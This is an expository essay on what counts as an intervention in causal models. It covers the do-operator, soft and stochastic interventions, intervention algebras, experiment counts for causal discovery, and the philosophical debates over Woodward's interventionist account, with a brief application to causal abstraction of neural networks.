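# What counts as an intervention in a causal model, and how the answer affects causal abstraction

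## What does it mean to intervene in a causal model?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the quantities in a system depend on one another, detailed enough to predict what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. Such a change is called an intervention. An ordinary statistical model cannot predict the effects of interventions. Given enough records of barometers and weather, it will predict rain from a falling needle, but it cannot predict that pushing the needle down with a finger will have no effect on the weather. Predictions about interventions are most of what makes a model causal.

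In textbooks, an intervention replaces one part of a causal model and leaves the rest unchanged. This definition is harder to apply than to state. A doctor can lower a patient's cholesterol in several ways, with different effects on the heart, so "lowering cholesterol" may not name a single intervention. Researchers overwrite a neural network's internal states to find out which algorithm it runs, and their conclusions depend on which changes they allow.

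### Variables, mechanisms and outside inputs

A structural causal model has a set of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism: a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables and from an outside input. In symbols,

Xⱼ = fⱼ(paⱼ, εⱼ),

where paⱼ stands for the variables that the function takes in (the "parents", or direct causes, of Xⱼ) and εⱼ for the outside input, a catch-all for the influences that the model leaves out. The model also assigns a probability distribution to the outside inputs. Once they have values, the mechanisms fix everything else. Some writers, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out, keep the name "structural causal model" for the case where the outside inputs are statistically independent of one another. That independence matters a good deal, because it rules out a hidden common cause behind two of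 the variables.

Every such model has a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose mechanism uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact test for "uses": Y is a parent of X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes what X's mechanism returns. The standard theory assumes that the graph is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its arrows never form a cycle, so one can compute the variables in order, causes before effects.

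The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a homely example, a gas grill with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other outside settings are 0 or 1. With the knob at 3 and everything else at 1, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with Flame = 1. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3. This is because the equations of a causal model are closer to lines in a computer program, where the right-hand side sets the left and not the reverse. If Flame = Gas level × Igniter were plain algebra and had to stay true, a flame of 1 with the igniter pressed would force the gas level down to 1.

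Chance enters through the outside inputs. Take two variables, A and B, with

A = ε_A, B = A + ε_B,

where ε_A and ε_B are independent and both follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of B is then 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance of A and B is 1, because A is the part they share. The covariance matrix is (1, 1; 1, 2). For normal variables the means and covariances are the whole distribution, so there is nothing more to learn about A and B from watching them.

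### Causal Bayesian networks and the Markov property

For many purposes the functions are more than one needs. A causal Bayesian network keeps the graph and replaces each function with the conditional distribution of the variable given its parents. In the example the mechanism for A becomes N(0, 1), and the mechanism for B becomes N(a, 1) whenever A has the value a. Multiplying the conditional distributions together gives the joint distribution:

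p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | pa₁) × … × p(xₙ | paₙ).

The drawback is that a network no longer determines what would have happened in an individual case. Suppose, as in another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer and 6% of unexposed people do. Ted was exposed and developed lung cancer. The network is consistent with any probability from 0.45 to 1 that he would have stayed healthy without the exposure. A structural model with its functions filled in gives a single probability. Predicting the effects of interventions does not require this extra detail.

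A distribution is Markov with respect to a graph if it factorises as above, with one term for each variable, conditional only on that variable's parents. For distributions that have a density, this is equivalent to each variable being independent of its non-descendants given its parents. These independences come from the missing arrows. The chain X → Y → Z has no arrow from X to Z, so in any distribution that is Markov with respect to it, X and Z must be independent given Y. The reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z impose the same condition. Graphs that imply the same independences are called "Markov equivalent", and no test for independence can tell them apart, on any amount of observational data. In the graph X → Y ← Z, by contrast, X and Z are independent without conditioning on Y, but may become dependent given Y.

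Every acyclic structural model with independent outside inputs produces a distribution that is Markov with respect to its own graph. This property can fail when the variables are chosen carelessly. If X, Y and Z are independent and a model includes only the sums U = X + Y and W = Y + Z, then U and W are correlated although neither causes the other, so a graph with no arrow between them will not fit their distribution.

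Between A and B there is no missing arrow to test. Every joint distribution of two variables is Markov with respect to A → B, and equally so with respect to B → A. It is worth building the reversed model explicitly, because it looks less natural and fits just as well. Let B come first, with distribution N(0, 2), and compute A as half of B plus fresh noise of variance ½:

B = ε′_B, A = B/2 + ε′_A.

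The variance of A is ¼ × 2 + ½ = 1, and the covariance is ½ × 2 = 1. The covariance matrix is therefore the same, (1, 1; 1, 2), and so is the distribution. Nobody can tell the two models apart by recording pairs of A and B, however many they record.

We can't tell the causal direction from the data partly because the noise is normally distributed. With linear mechanisms, independent noise and no hidden common causes, almost any other noise distribution would let us infer the direction from the data. The normal case is useful because the A → B and B → A models differ only in what they predict under intervention.

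### The do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for an operation on a causal model that replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X but keeps the arrows out of it. This is called a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism of X with a different mechanism, which may still depend on X's causes.

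For a causal Bayesian network the operation amounts to striking one term from the product. If the intervention sets X_k to the value x_k, then

p(x₁, …, xₙ | do(X_k = x_k)) = the product of p(xᵢ | paᵢ) over all i other than k

for every combination of values in which X_k has the value x_k, and zero for every other combination. This is the truncated factorisation formula. It also goes by "g-formula" and "manipulation theorem", because the epidemiologist James Robins published it in 1986 and two other groups later arrived at it independently. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) gives a slightly more general version, in which a new density for X_k takes the place of the deleted term. A coin flip that decides who gets a drug fits that version, as does a fixed dose for everyone.

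In the A → B model of the example, the joint distribution is p(a) × p(b | a). The intervention do(B = 5) removes p(b | a) and leaves p(a), so A keeps its distribution N(0, 1). In the B → A model, the joint distribution is p(b) × p(a | b). The same intervention removes p(b) and leaves p(a | b = 5). Since A is half of B plus noise of variance ½, A now has the distribution N(2.5, 0.5). The two models give the same distribution for the observed data but different predictions about what happens when somebody sets B.

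Observing that B = 5 is different from setting B to 5. Suppose B comes out at 5 without any intervention, though it reaches 5 or more only about once in five thousand draws. In the A → B model, B is the sum of two independent quantities with the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of B's deviation from its mean. The best guess for A is therefore 2.5, with a remaining variance of 0.5. The B → A model also gives N(2.5, 0.5), because conditioning on an observation uses only the joint distribution, which the two models share. The same pattern holds with the variables' roles swapped and A at 3.

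| | A → B model | B → A model |
|---|---|---|
| A, after observing B = 5 | N(2.5, 0.5) | N(2.5, 0.5) |
| A, after do(B = 5) | N(0, 1) | N(2.5, 0.5) |
| B, after observing A = 3 | N(3, 1) | N(3, 1) |
| B, after do(A = 3) | N(3, 1) | N(0, 2) |

Observing a variable and intervening on it are equivalent when the variable has no causes in the model. If it does have causes, observing its value provides evidence about them, but setting its value by intervention does not.

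Observing and intervening can also give different probabilities when two variables are effects of a common cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. If Cheryl has eaten a banana, the chance of a migraine is about 0.65. If somebody makes her eat one, the chance is 0.26, the same as if somebody stops her from eating one.

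All these calculations assume that replacing one mechanism leaves the others intact, a property called autonomy or modularity. This is true by definition in the model but can fail in the world. Wang and colleagues note that giving patients a treatment may change how they behave or report their symptoms, in which case the mechanism for the outcome is no longer the one that operated when patients chose the treatment themselves.

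### Three uses of one word

An intervention in a causal model leaves the other mechanisms unchanged by definition, but an action in the world may change them. People use the word "intervention" for the operation on the model, the action in the world, and the link between the two.

An intervention can be a mathematical operation that turns one causal model into another, or an action that a person takes in the world, such as giving a drug, turning a knob or passing a law. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) defines actions without referring to causal models. It defines an action as anything that results in some distribution of the measured quantities, including leaving the system alone.

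An experimenter who reports having "intervened on B" describes an action and also claims that this action corresponds to do(B = 5), rather than to some other operation or to none. Jørgensen and colleagues call a rule that decides such claims an interpretation of actions. Some actions can have no matching intervention under such a rule, and the model can contain interventions that no available action carries out.

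The grill example shows how the three differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests setting the flame independently of the gas by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. Writing Flame = 1 is the operation, and pouring and lighting the kerosene is the action. The three equations do not settle whether that action counts as setting the flame and nothing else. Suppose some kerosene lands on the steak, and the steak burns although the flame is low. One cook might conclude that the equation for the meat was wrong, while another might reply that this was never an intervention on the flame alone. This dispute rarely arises in a randomised drug trial, because a coin flip decides who takes the drug and most people accept that as setting the treatment.

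Ordinary causal predictions conflate the operation on the model with the action in the world. For example, the A → B model predicts that if you intervene to set B to 5, A will still follow N(0, 1). The model determines the distribution of A, but it doesn't specify what a person would have to do to set B to 5. Jørgensen and colleagues think the notation makes this easy to miss, since people write do(·) for both operations and actions. They cite a 1998 paper in which David Galles and Pearl define "the action" do(X = x) as a minimal change in the model. The complaint seems fair. The operation is precise, but that doesn't make the experiment precise unless somebody specifies which action corresponds to the operation.

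The link becomes harder to supply when one causal model serves as a description of another, which is the subject of the theory of causal abstraction. The detailed model might be a neural network with many thousands of internal values, and the simple one an algorithm with a handful of variables. As Geiger and colleagues remark, people in one sense already know all the low-level causal facts about such a network. They lack an account that is both understandable and faithful to the network. A faithful causal account has to give the right answers under intervention. But the two models have different variables, so somebody has to decide which changes to the network correspond to an operation such as do(B = 5) in the algorithm, and there may be thousands of candidates. The more of them one admits, the more predictions the algorithm has to get right; if one admits very few, a poor description can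 pass. This decision only matches operations in one model with operations in the other, and does not settle which actions carry out the operations in the detailed model. That is easy to settle for a neural network, because a researcher can set any internal value exactly, but nobody has that kind of access to a brain or an economy.

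## Which changes to a model have been called interventions?

Most writing on causal models deals only with hard interventions, so "intervention" often just means do(X = x), as Lorenz and Tull (2023) remark in *Causal models in string diagrams*. They define the term much more broadly, as any change to the mechanisms that keeps the same variables. Replacing a causal model with a completely different model of the same variables is therefore an intervention too. Most operations that researchers use fall between these extremes and differ mainly in how much of the old mechanism they keep.

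### Constants, coin flips and shifts

In the earlier A → B model, where B = A + ε_B, the simplest intervention on B is a hard intervention such as do(B = 5). In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994), Pearl pictured a hard intervention as an external force taking over the variable. He gave the force its own node in the graph, with an arrow into the variable. The node has one value for each constant the force might impose, plus the value "idle" for no intervention.

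A stochastic intervention replaces the mechanism with a random draw that ignores B's causes. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) allows the draw to have any distribution, so a hard intervention is the special case that puts all the probability on one value. A randomised trial is a stochastic intervention, although people usually describe its results with do(·). Correa and Bareinboim explain in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (2020) that this works because only the random assignment influenced who received treatment x, so the outcomes of the people who received it follow the same distribution as under do(X = x). The outcomes of the whole trial mix the treatments, so they don't follow that distribution.

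A shift intervention keeps the old mechanism and adds a fixed amount to its result. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) uses income as an example. Assigning people incomes at random would be enormously expensive, and giving anyone too little to live on would be unethical. Researchers could instead add $10,000 a year to what each person already earns. Income would still depend on education, parental income and its other causes.

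All of these count as soft interventions if the term covers any replacement mechanism. The table shows one of each applied to B, along with a soft intervention that reverses A's influence.

| Operation on B | New mechanism for B | Distribution of B | Covariance of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A + ε_B | N(0, 2) | 1 |
| Hard | 5 | always 5 | 0 |
| Stochastic | a fresh draw from N(0, 2) | N(0, 2) | 0 |
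| Shift | A + ε_B + 2 | N(2, 2) | 1 |
| Reversal | −A + ε_B | N(0, 2) | −1 |

A keeps its distribution N(0, 1) in every row. The stochastic intervention also leaves B's distribution unchanged and removes only the dependence between the two variables. The shift adds 2 to B and preserves the dependence. In the B → A model, adding 2 to B would also raise the mean of A from 0 to 1, since A is half of B plus noise. An experimenter who can only add 2 to B, not set its value, can therefore still find out which of the two models is right.

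Every row fits a general definition that de Aguas and Jullum (2026) adopt in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*. To intervene on a variable, one chooses the variables its new mechanism will depend on, a new function and, if necessary, a fresh source of randomness. Choosing no variables and a constant function gives a hard intervention. The new function may also use the variable's original outside input. This allows the shift A + ε_B + 2, which needs the same ε_B as before, and policies that respond to the value a variable would have taken anyway, such as a rule that halves any dose above some limit.

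### Which arrows survive

Eberhardt and Scheines divide interventions by what happens to the arrows into the target. A structural intervention makes the target independent of all its causes, which removes all of those arrows. Hard and stochastic interventions both do this. A parametric intervention keeps the arrows but changes how the target depends on its causes, as the income supplement does. Many writers call the two kinds "perfect" and "imperfect". *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) classes a complete gene knockout as perfect and gene silencing as imperfect.

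Some variables may not allow structural interventions. Eberhardt and Scheines cite an argument by the philosopher John Campbell about mental states. One can make a person believe something, but the new belief will still depend on the person's earlier beliefs and experiences. If it didn't, it would be doubtful whether this was still the same person.

An intervention can also add arrows. Correa and Bareinboim imagine a school where students sign up for after-hours tutoring if they feel motivated. The school then makes tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and stops offering it to everyone else. The arrow from motivation to tutoring disappears, and a new one runs from past grades to tutoring. A hard intervention can only remove arrows, but because other interventions can add them, one has to check the independences in the graphs of both policies to decide whether data gathered under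 one can predict the effects of the other. Correa and Bareinboim say that Pearl and Robins reached an incorrect conclusion in a 1995 paper by overlooking this.

Definitions of a soft intervention disagree about new arrows:

- Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, let the new mechanism depend only on variables that the old one already used. They need the restriction for "soft abstraction", their extension of causal abstraction beyond hard interventions.
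- Correa and Bareinboim allow new arrows if the resulting graph has no cycles. De Aguas and Jullum guarantee this by choosing the new parents from variables that the target does not affect.
- Geiger and colleagues let the new mechanism be a function of every variable in the model, including the target itself, so cycles can appear.

The more permissive definitions fit real policies better, but they make it harder to learn from experiments when nobody knows exactly what the intervention did. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) describes each intervention by its targets and their new parents. Different combinations of a graph and an intervention can then imply the same independences, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

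An intervention may also have one target or several. Geiger and colleagues call any intervention with a single target "atomic", while Correa and Bareinboim use the word for one that sets a variable to a constant, as Pearl did. The meaning of "stochastic" also varies. Correa and Bareinboim apply it to a policy that cuts smoking among under-21s by 90%, even though smoking would still depend on peer pressure and other risk factors. *Differentiable Causal Discovery Under Latent Interventions* (2022) uses the word only for draws that do not depend on the variable's causes. It also requires a soft intervention to keep at least one parent, so it does not count hard interventions as soft, whereas Geiger and colleagues do.

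### Interventionals

The smoking policy also sets the new probability of smoking to a tenth of what the old mechanism gave, and the income supplement adds to whatever income a person had. To express either as a soft intervention, one has to know the old mechanism and copy it into the new one.

Geiger and colleagues define a broader operation that removes this need. An interventional is a function that takes the old mechanisms of its target variables and returns new ones. They compare it to the parametric interventions of Eberhardt and Scheines, whose new mechanisms can also depend on the old. A soft intervention is an interventional that returns the same mechanisms whatever the old ones were, and a hard intervention is a soft intervention that returns constants. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their models, so stochastic interventions have no separate place in this ordering,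 but they would fall between hard and soft interventions if probability were included.

Their example has two variables. X takes a whole number from 0 to 9, and its mechanism sets it to 0. Y is True if X exceeds 5 and False otherwise. Three possible operations on Y are fixing it to True, replacing its rule with "X is at most 5", and negating whatever rule it has.

| Operation on Y | Rule after one application | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 7 | Rule after two applications |
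|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X > 5 | False | True | X > 5 |
| Fix to True (hard) | True | True | True | True |
| Replace the rule (soft) | X ≤ 5 | True | False | X ≤ 5 |
| Negate the rule (interventional) | X ≤ 5 | True | False | X > 5 |

With X at 0, all three operations make Y True. When X is set to 7, Y stays True only under the hard intervention, which removes the arrow from X to Y so that Y no longer responds to X. Replacing the rule once and negating it once produce models with the same equations and the same graph. The two operations differ only when repeated. Replacing the rule with "X is at most 5" a second time changes nothing, while negating it a second time restores the original model.

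More generally, a soft intervention can make any change that an interventional makes to one particular model, by specifying the resulting mechanisms in full. Interventionals add something only when they are applied repeatedly or to more than one model. For example, "add 2 to B" makes sense in both the A → B model and the B → A model. In the first, it changes B's mechanism from A + ε_B to A + ε_B + 2, and in the second, from a draw from N(0, 2) to a draw from N(2, 2). The soft intervention that gives B the mechanism A + ε_B + 2 works only in the first model, because A already depends on B in the second and the new mechanism would create a cycle. An experimenter who doesn't yet know which model is right can therefore describe the change as "add 2 to B", but not as a particular soft intervention.

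If the new mechanisms are unrestricted, an interventional can also produce a model with no solution or with more than one. Geiger and colleagues describe an interventional that targets X and Y together. It sets X to 6 when Y is True and to 0 when Y is False, and it negates Y's rule, which was "X exceeds 5". If Y is True, X is 6, which makes Y False. If Y is False, X is 0, which makes Y True. The new model therefore has no solution. Applying the interventional again restores Y's original rule, and the model then has two solutions: X = 6 with Y True, and X = 0 with Y False.

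### Intervention algebras

Geiger and colleagues want to be able to edit mechanisms while keeping two properties that make hard interventions easy to work with. The notation x ∘ y means performing x and then y.

- If x and y set different variables, the order does not matter: x ∘ y = y ∘ x.
- If x and y set the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier one: x ∘ y = y.

These rules are enough to simplify any sequence of hard interventions. For example, do(X = 3), then do(Y = True), then do(X = 7) simplifies to do(X = 7) and do(Y = True), in either order, because the last step overrides the first. In general, we delete every step that a later step on the same variable overrides, then sort the rest into a fixed order. Two sequences have the same effect on every model exactly when they simplify to the same list.

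A set of operations is an intervention algebra if its members combine in the same way as the hard interventions on some set of variables. Geiger and colleagues prove that the two rules capture this structure completely. Any collection of operations can be divided into groups and given the rules that order does not matter between groups and that, within a group, the later operation cancels the earlier. The result matches the hard interventions on a set of variables, where each group is a variable and each operation in the group is one of its values.

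Soft interventions on single variables, together with all their combinations, pass this test. A second replacement of Y's rule completely overrides the first. In the matching set of variables, the values of the new "Y" are whole rules, such as "Always True" or "X is at most 5".

Interventionals in general do not satisfy the cancellation rule, under which a later change to a variable replaces an earlier one. If the rule held, negating a variable twice would leave one negation, but it leaves none. Shifts break the rule too. Adding 2 to B and then 3 adds 5, whereas the rule would leave only the 3. The income supplement is a shift, so even this ordinary experimental treatment does not behave like setting a variable.

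Some families of interventionals do pass. Geiger and colleagues give the example of operations that fix one decimal digit of the whole number a variable's mechanism returns. Fixing the digit in position p (0 for units, 1 for tens) to q means subtracting that digit's current contribution and adding q × 10^p. If the mechanism returns 372, fixing the tens digit to 9 gives 372 − 70 + 90 = 392. Fixing the units digit to 5 then gives 395, as does applying the two operations in the opposite order. Fixing the tens digit again, this time to 1, replaces the 9 and gives 315.

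These operations combine exactly as hard interventions do in a model with a separate variable for each digit. None of them is a hard or soft intervention on the original number, because the old mechanism still determines the other digits. Geiger and colleagues need operations like this because a neural network may store a quantity in a pattern across many neurons, and overwriting those neurons completely would destroy whatever else they store. Their "distributed interchange interventions" change only the relevant part of the pattern.

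The test concerns only how operations combine, so a set of operations can pass it without representing anything of causal interest. For example, operations that each set one digit of a blood pressure reading would pass, but doctors don't think of the tens digit as something to treat.

### How many experiments it takes to find a graph

Eberhardt and Scheines show that whether an intervention removes arrows or keeps them affects what experiments can reveal. Suppose a researcher has N variables, does not know the graph, and can choose which variables to intervene on in each experiment. The table gives the number of experiments that is always enough to identify the graph. The counts for structural interventions come from their earlier papers with Clark Glymour.

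| Type of intervention | One variable per experiment | Several variables per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | N − 1 | log₂(N) + 1 |
| Parametric | N − 1 | 1 |

For eight variables, that means seven experiments of either type with one target each, four structural experiments with several targets, or a single parametric experiment. The results rest on several assumptions:

- The distribution is Markov with respect to the graph, and the graph has no cycles.
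- The distribution is also "faithful", meaning that it has no independences beyond those the graph implies. This rules out two causal paths that happen to cancel each other.
- No two of the variables have an unmeasured common cause, a condition called causal sufficiency.
- Each intervention comes from outside the system and directly affects only its target, and simultaneous interventions are independent of one another.
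- Each experiment reveals the true independences, so sampling error plays no part.

Structural interventions lose information by removing arrows. Suppose that A and B both cause C, and that A also causes B. Randomising C cuts both arrows into it, so C varies independently of A and B, just as it would if neither caused it. A and B are still correlated, but the correlation does not show which causes the other. A further experiment that randomises A would show that C responds to A.

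Randomising several variables together is quicker, but it removes any arrow between two of the targets. A hard intervention on two neighbouring variables makes the effect of one on the other unidentifiable, as *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* (2022) notes. The researcher therefore needs, for every pair, an experiment that randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. Binary labels show why the number of experiments need only grow logarithmically with the number of variables. If eight variables are labelled from 000 to 111, the researcher can run one experiment for each position, randomising the variables that have a 1 there. Any two labels differ in some position, so three experiments cover every pair. One round of passive observation, to find out which pairs have an arrow between them, brings the total to four.

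Parametric interventions leave the arrows in place, so they do not interfere with one another, and a researcher can intervene on N − 1 of N variables in the same experiment. Suppose an arrow connects X and Y, and each subject receives a random addition to X. If X causes Y, the size of the addition correlates with Y. If Y causes X, it does not, though the addition and Y may become dependent among subjects with the same value of X. The additions have to vary, so some people might get $10,000 and others $5,000. At most one variable can go without an addition, because the direction of an arrow between two such variables could remain unknown.

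Eberhardt and Scheines warn against concluding that parametric interventions are simply better. Finding the graph from a single experiment with parametric interventions takes more independence tests, and the tests condition on more variables, so the experiment needs more data. Unmeasured common causes are a bigger problem. Randomising a variable removes any correlation that such a cause produces between that variable and the others, but a parametric intervention does not. They give two graphs over A, B and C that differ only in whether A causes B, with a hidden common cause behind each pair of variables. Parametric interventions on all three variables cannot distinguish these graphs.

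The effect of hidden causes varies from case to case. With only two measured variables, X and Y, parametric interventions on both will reveal any arrow between them even if they share a hidden cause, because an addition to X shows up in Y only if X affects Y. Hidden causes also affect structural interventions, for which log₂(N) + 1 experiments may no longer be enough. Eberhardt and Scheines had no general theorem for these cases, and they doubted that either kind of intervention is generally "weaker" or "stronger" than the other. Their counts also apply only to complete identification. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) points out that the counts do not describe which graphs remain possible when the experiments identify only part of the structure.

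Eberhardt later returned to experiments with one target each in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, this time without assuming causal sufficiency. He concluded that such experiments cannot identify the graph in general without assumptions about the mathematical form of the mechanisms. The alternative is a large set of experiments that each intervene on many variables at once. Pepinsky (2014), in *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery*, found this surprising, because manipulating one variable does isolate its effects, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. Both can be true because randomising X shows whether X affects Z, but may not show whether it does so directly or only through other variables.

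## When does an action in the world count as an intervention?

For their results, Eberhardt and Scheines assume that every intervention comes from outside the system and directly affects only its target. Scientists often disagree about whether a real action meets these conditions. In the nineteenth century, Pasteur and Pouchet argued about spontaneous generation, the idea that life can arise from lifeless matter. Experimenters tried to rid air of living things by passing it through sulphuric acid, heating it or filtering it through cotton. As Baumgartner and Drouet explain in *Identifying intervention variables* (2013), the dispute was largely about these treatments. Supporters of spontaneous generation thought that air contained a lifeless ingredient from which life could form, and the treatments might have destroyed that ingredient too.

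An action can be freely chosen without counting as an intervention. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two counterexamples. An experimenter could look up the atmospheric pressure and freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match it. The needle would still predict storms, although moving it doesn't cause them. Or patients might recover from the placebo effect of receiving a drug, while the drug itself does nothing.

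### Woodward's four conditions

The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote that encyclopedia entry, replaces freedom with conditions on the action's causes and effects. His book *Making Things Happen* (2003) states them for an "intervention variable" I, such as a coin toss that decides who takes a drug. I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch, so that for some values of I, X depends only on I and not on its other causes.
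3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a path that does not go through X.

An intervention on X occurs when I takes a value that fixes the value of X. Each condition excludes a different kind of action:

| Condition | Action that breaks it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assigning patients to a drug that they never take | The assignment does not change who takes the drug |
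| 2 | Giving people $10,000 on top of their income | Income still depends on education and its other causes |
| 3 | Giving patients a drug that has a placebo effect | Patients recover even if the drug does nothing |
| 4 | Setting a barometer's needle to match the atmospheric pressure | The needle still predicts storms |

Baumgartner and Drouet consider the second condition the least important, because an action that meets the other three, such as the income supplement, can still reveal whether X causes Y. Breaking the third or fourth condition is more serious, since it can make X look like a cause of Y when it isn't. Suppose researchers give people an antidepressant to find out whether depression causes insomnia. If the drug also makes people sleepy, they will sleep better whether or not depression affects sleep. The experiment is informative only if somebody has already studied the drug's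 side effects.

An action can therefore be an intervention with respect to one outcome but not another. The drug that makes patients sleepy is not an intervention on depression with respect to insomnia, but it could be one with respect to an outcome that sleepiness does not affect. The conditions also do not require a human agent, so a natural process can satisfy them. Scientists call such cases "natural experiments".

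The conditions would also settle the earlier argument between two cooks about whether lighting kerosene under a grill counts as setting the flame. If kerosene lands on the steak, pouring it affects the meat through a path that bypasses the flame, so the third condition fails. But the cooks can only conclude this if they already know what kerosene does to a steak, which is itself a causal fact.

### Pearl's mechanisms and Dawid's regimes

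For Pearl, an action is an intervention on X if it changes the mechanism for X and no other in the real system, as the do-operator does in a model.

Pearl requires an intervention to leave every other mechanism in the model unchanged, whereas Woodward restricts only how the action can be connected to the outcome Y. Suppose patients lose a day's pay when they visit a clinic to receive a drug, and that pay has no effect on recovery. The visit can be an intervention on treatment with respect to recovery in Woodward's sense. In a model that includes pay, it is not Pearl's do(treatment), because it changes the mechanism for pay as well as the one for treatment.

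The mechanisms that Pearl wants undisturbed also include any mechanism by which X affects Y. The encyclopedia entry points out that including this mechanism would be circular if interventions were used to define what it is for X to cause Y. Woodward wants to use them that way, so his conditions leave out the relationship between X and Y. Pearl instead takes causal mechanisms as given and defines interventions in terms of them.

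The statistician Philip Dawid adds an indicator of the regime to the model. For the earlier variables A and B, the indicator might be "idle" when nobody interferes and "5" when somebody sets B to 5. It resembles the node that Pearl used for an external force, but Dawid gives it no probability distribution, because it labels the circumstances in which the data arise. Causal assumptions specify what stays the same from one regime to another. The A → B model implies that the distribution of A is the same in both regimes, whereas the B → A model implies that the distribution of A given B = 5 is the same in both.

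This approach doesn't need a general definition of an intervention. Researchers can name the regimes they care about and argue that some distribution is the same across them. They can also test this with data from each regime. If two ways of setting B to 5 have different effects on A, they need different labels. The indicator makes the assumption explicit, but researchers still have to decide which actions belong under each label.

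### Is Woodward's definition circular?

Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. On his definition, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while other interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. Critics have long objected that manipulating X means causing it to change, so manipulation can't explain causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that they understated the problem, since an intervention must also meet several other causal conditions.

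Woodward replies that applying the definition requires knowing some causal facts, but not the one being tested. To decide whether a coin toss is an intervention on treatment with respect to recovery, we need to know whether the toss determines who takes the drug, whether it affects recovery other than through the drug, and whether it is correlated with other causes of recovery. We don't need to know whether the drug works. If we did, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn about causes from experiments.

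Accepting this reply means giving up on explaining causation in non-causal terms, which Menzies and Price had hoped to do. The definition still has content, because it affects what counts as a cause. For example, Woodward's theory implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, because an intervention on the watering would change whether the plant dies. Under theories that require a cause to transfer energy or momentum to its effect, the failure to water cannot be a cause.

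### Baumgartner's regress

In *Interdefining Causation and Intervention* (2009), the philosopher Michael Baumgartner asks how anyone could use the definitions to identify an intervention, setting aside whether they are circular. The first condition requires the coin toss to cause treatment. By Woodward's definition of a cause, this means that some intervention on the toss would change who gets treated. To establish that, we need an intervention variable for the toss, which must itself cause the toss. Establishing this requires another intervention variable, and so on without end.

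The third condition starts a second regress. To show that the toss affects recovery only through treatment, we must hold treatment fixed and check that no intervention on the toss changes recovery. Holding treatment fixed requires an intervention, which we would have to identify in the same way.

Woodward's reply to the circularity charge is that the causal facts needed to test a claim don't include the claim itself. This holds at every step of both regresses, but it doesn't stop either one, because each step requires another causal fact.

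Replying to another critic, Woodward has also said that we already know some variables in randomised trials to be intervention variables. Baumgartner agrees that we know this about coin tosses, but asks how. If we know it by applying Woodward's definitions, the regress starts again. If we rely on indirect evidence instead, we need a direct test to check that evidence against. For example, a ring's price is good evidence that it is gold only because chemists can test some rings and confirm that the expensive ones tend to be gold. Nobody can finish applying Woodward's definitions to even one case, so we cannot check indirect evidence of an intervention in this way.

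Baumgartner concludes that we must be using some other understanding of causation. One candidate is Patrick Suppes's theory, which relies on probabilities and the order of events. The toss comes before treatment and is correlated with it, and no third variable accounts for the correlation. Once we know who received treatment, knowing the result of the toss doesn't help us predict who recovers. Suppes's theory doesn't work well for causes that make their effects less likely, but we can use it to identify the coin toss as an intervention variable in a finite number of steps.

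Researchers could instead simply assume that a variable is an intervention variable. Suppose that I, Y and Z are each correlated with X, but independent of one another given X. Four graphs fit these data:

- I causes X, which causes Y and Z.
- Y causes X, which causes I and Z.
- Z causes X, which causes I and Y.
- X causes all three.

If we assume that I is an intervention variable for X, only the first graph is left. Assuming the same about Y leaves only the second graph, and about Z only the third. Each inference is valid, but at most one of the assumptions is true, and we cannot tell which from the data.

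Baumgartner and Drouet also consider methods that infer causal graphs from observational data, which do not rely on Woodward's definition of causation. They find that these methods identify an intervention variable only when they also reveal everything the intervention could have revealed, so the experiment would be unnecessary. In the example, data showing that I is a cause of X would already rule out the other three graphs.

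The regress shows that Woodward's two definitions are not a complete method for finding causes, but it is less damaging to them as an account of what causal claims mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in answer to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, that interventionists can accept purely observational data as evidence for a claim about what would happen under an intervention. Woodward could therefore accept Suppes's kind of evidence about the coin toss without accepting Suppes's theory of causation.

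Baumgartner would answer that indirect evidence is worthless unless someone can apply the definition directly in at least some cases. This seems too strict. Nobody could check the first thermometers against temperature itself, yet people came to trust them partly because different kinds of thermometer agreed.

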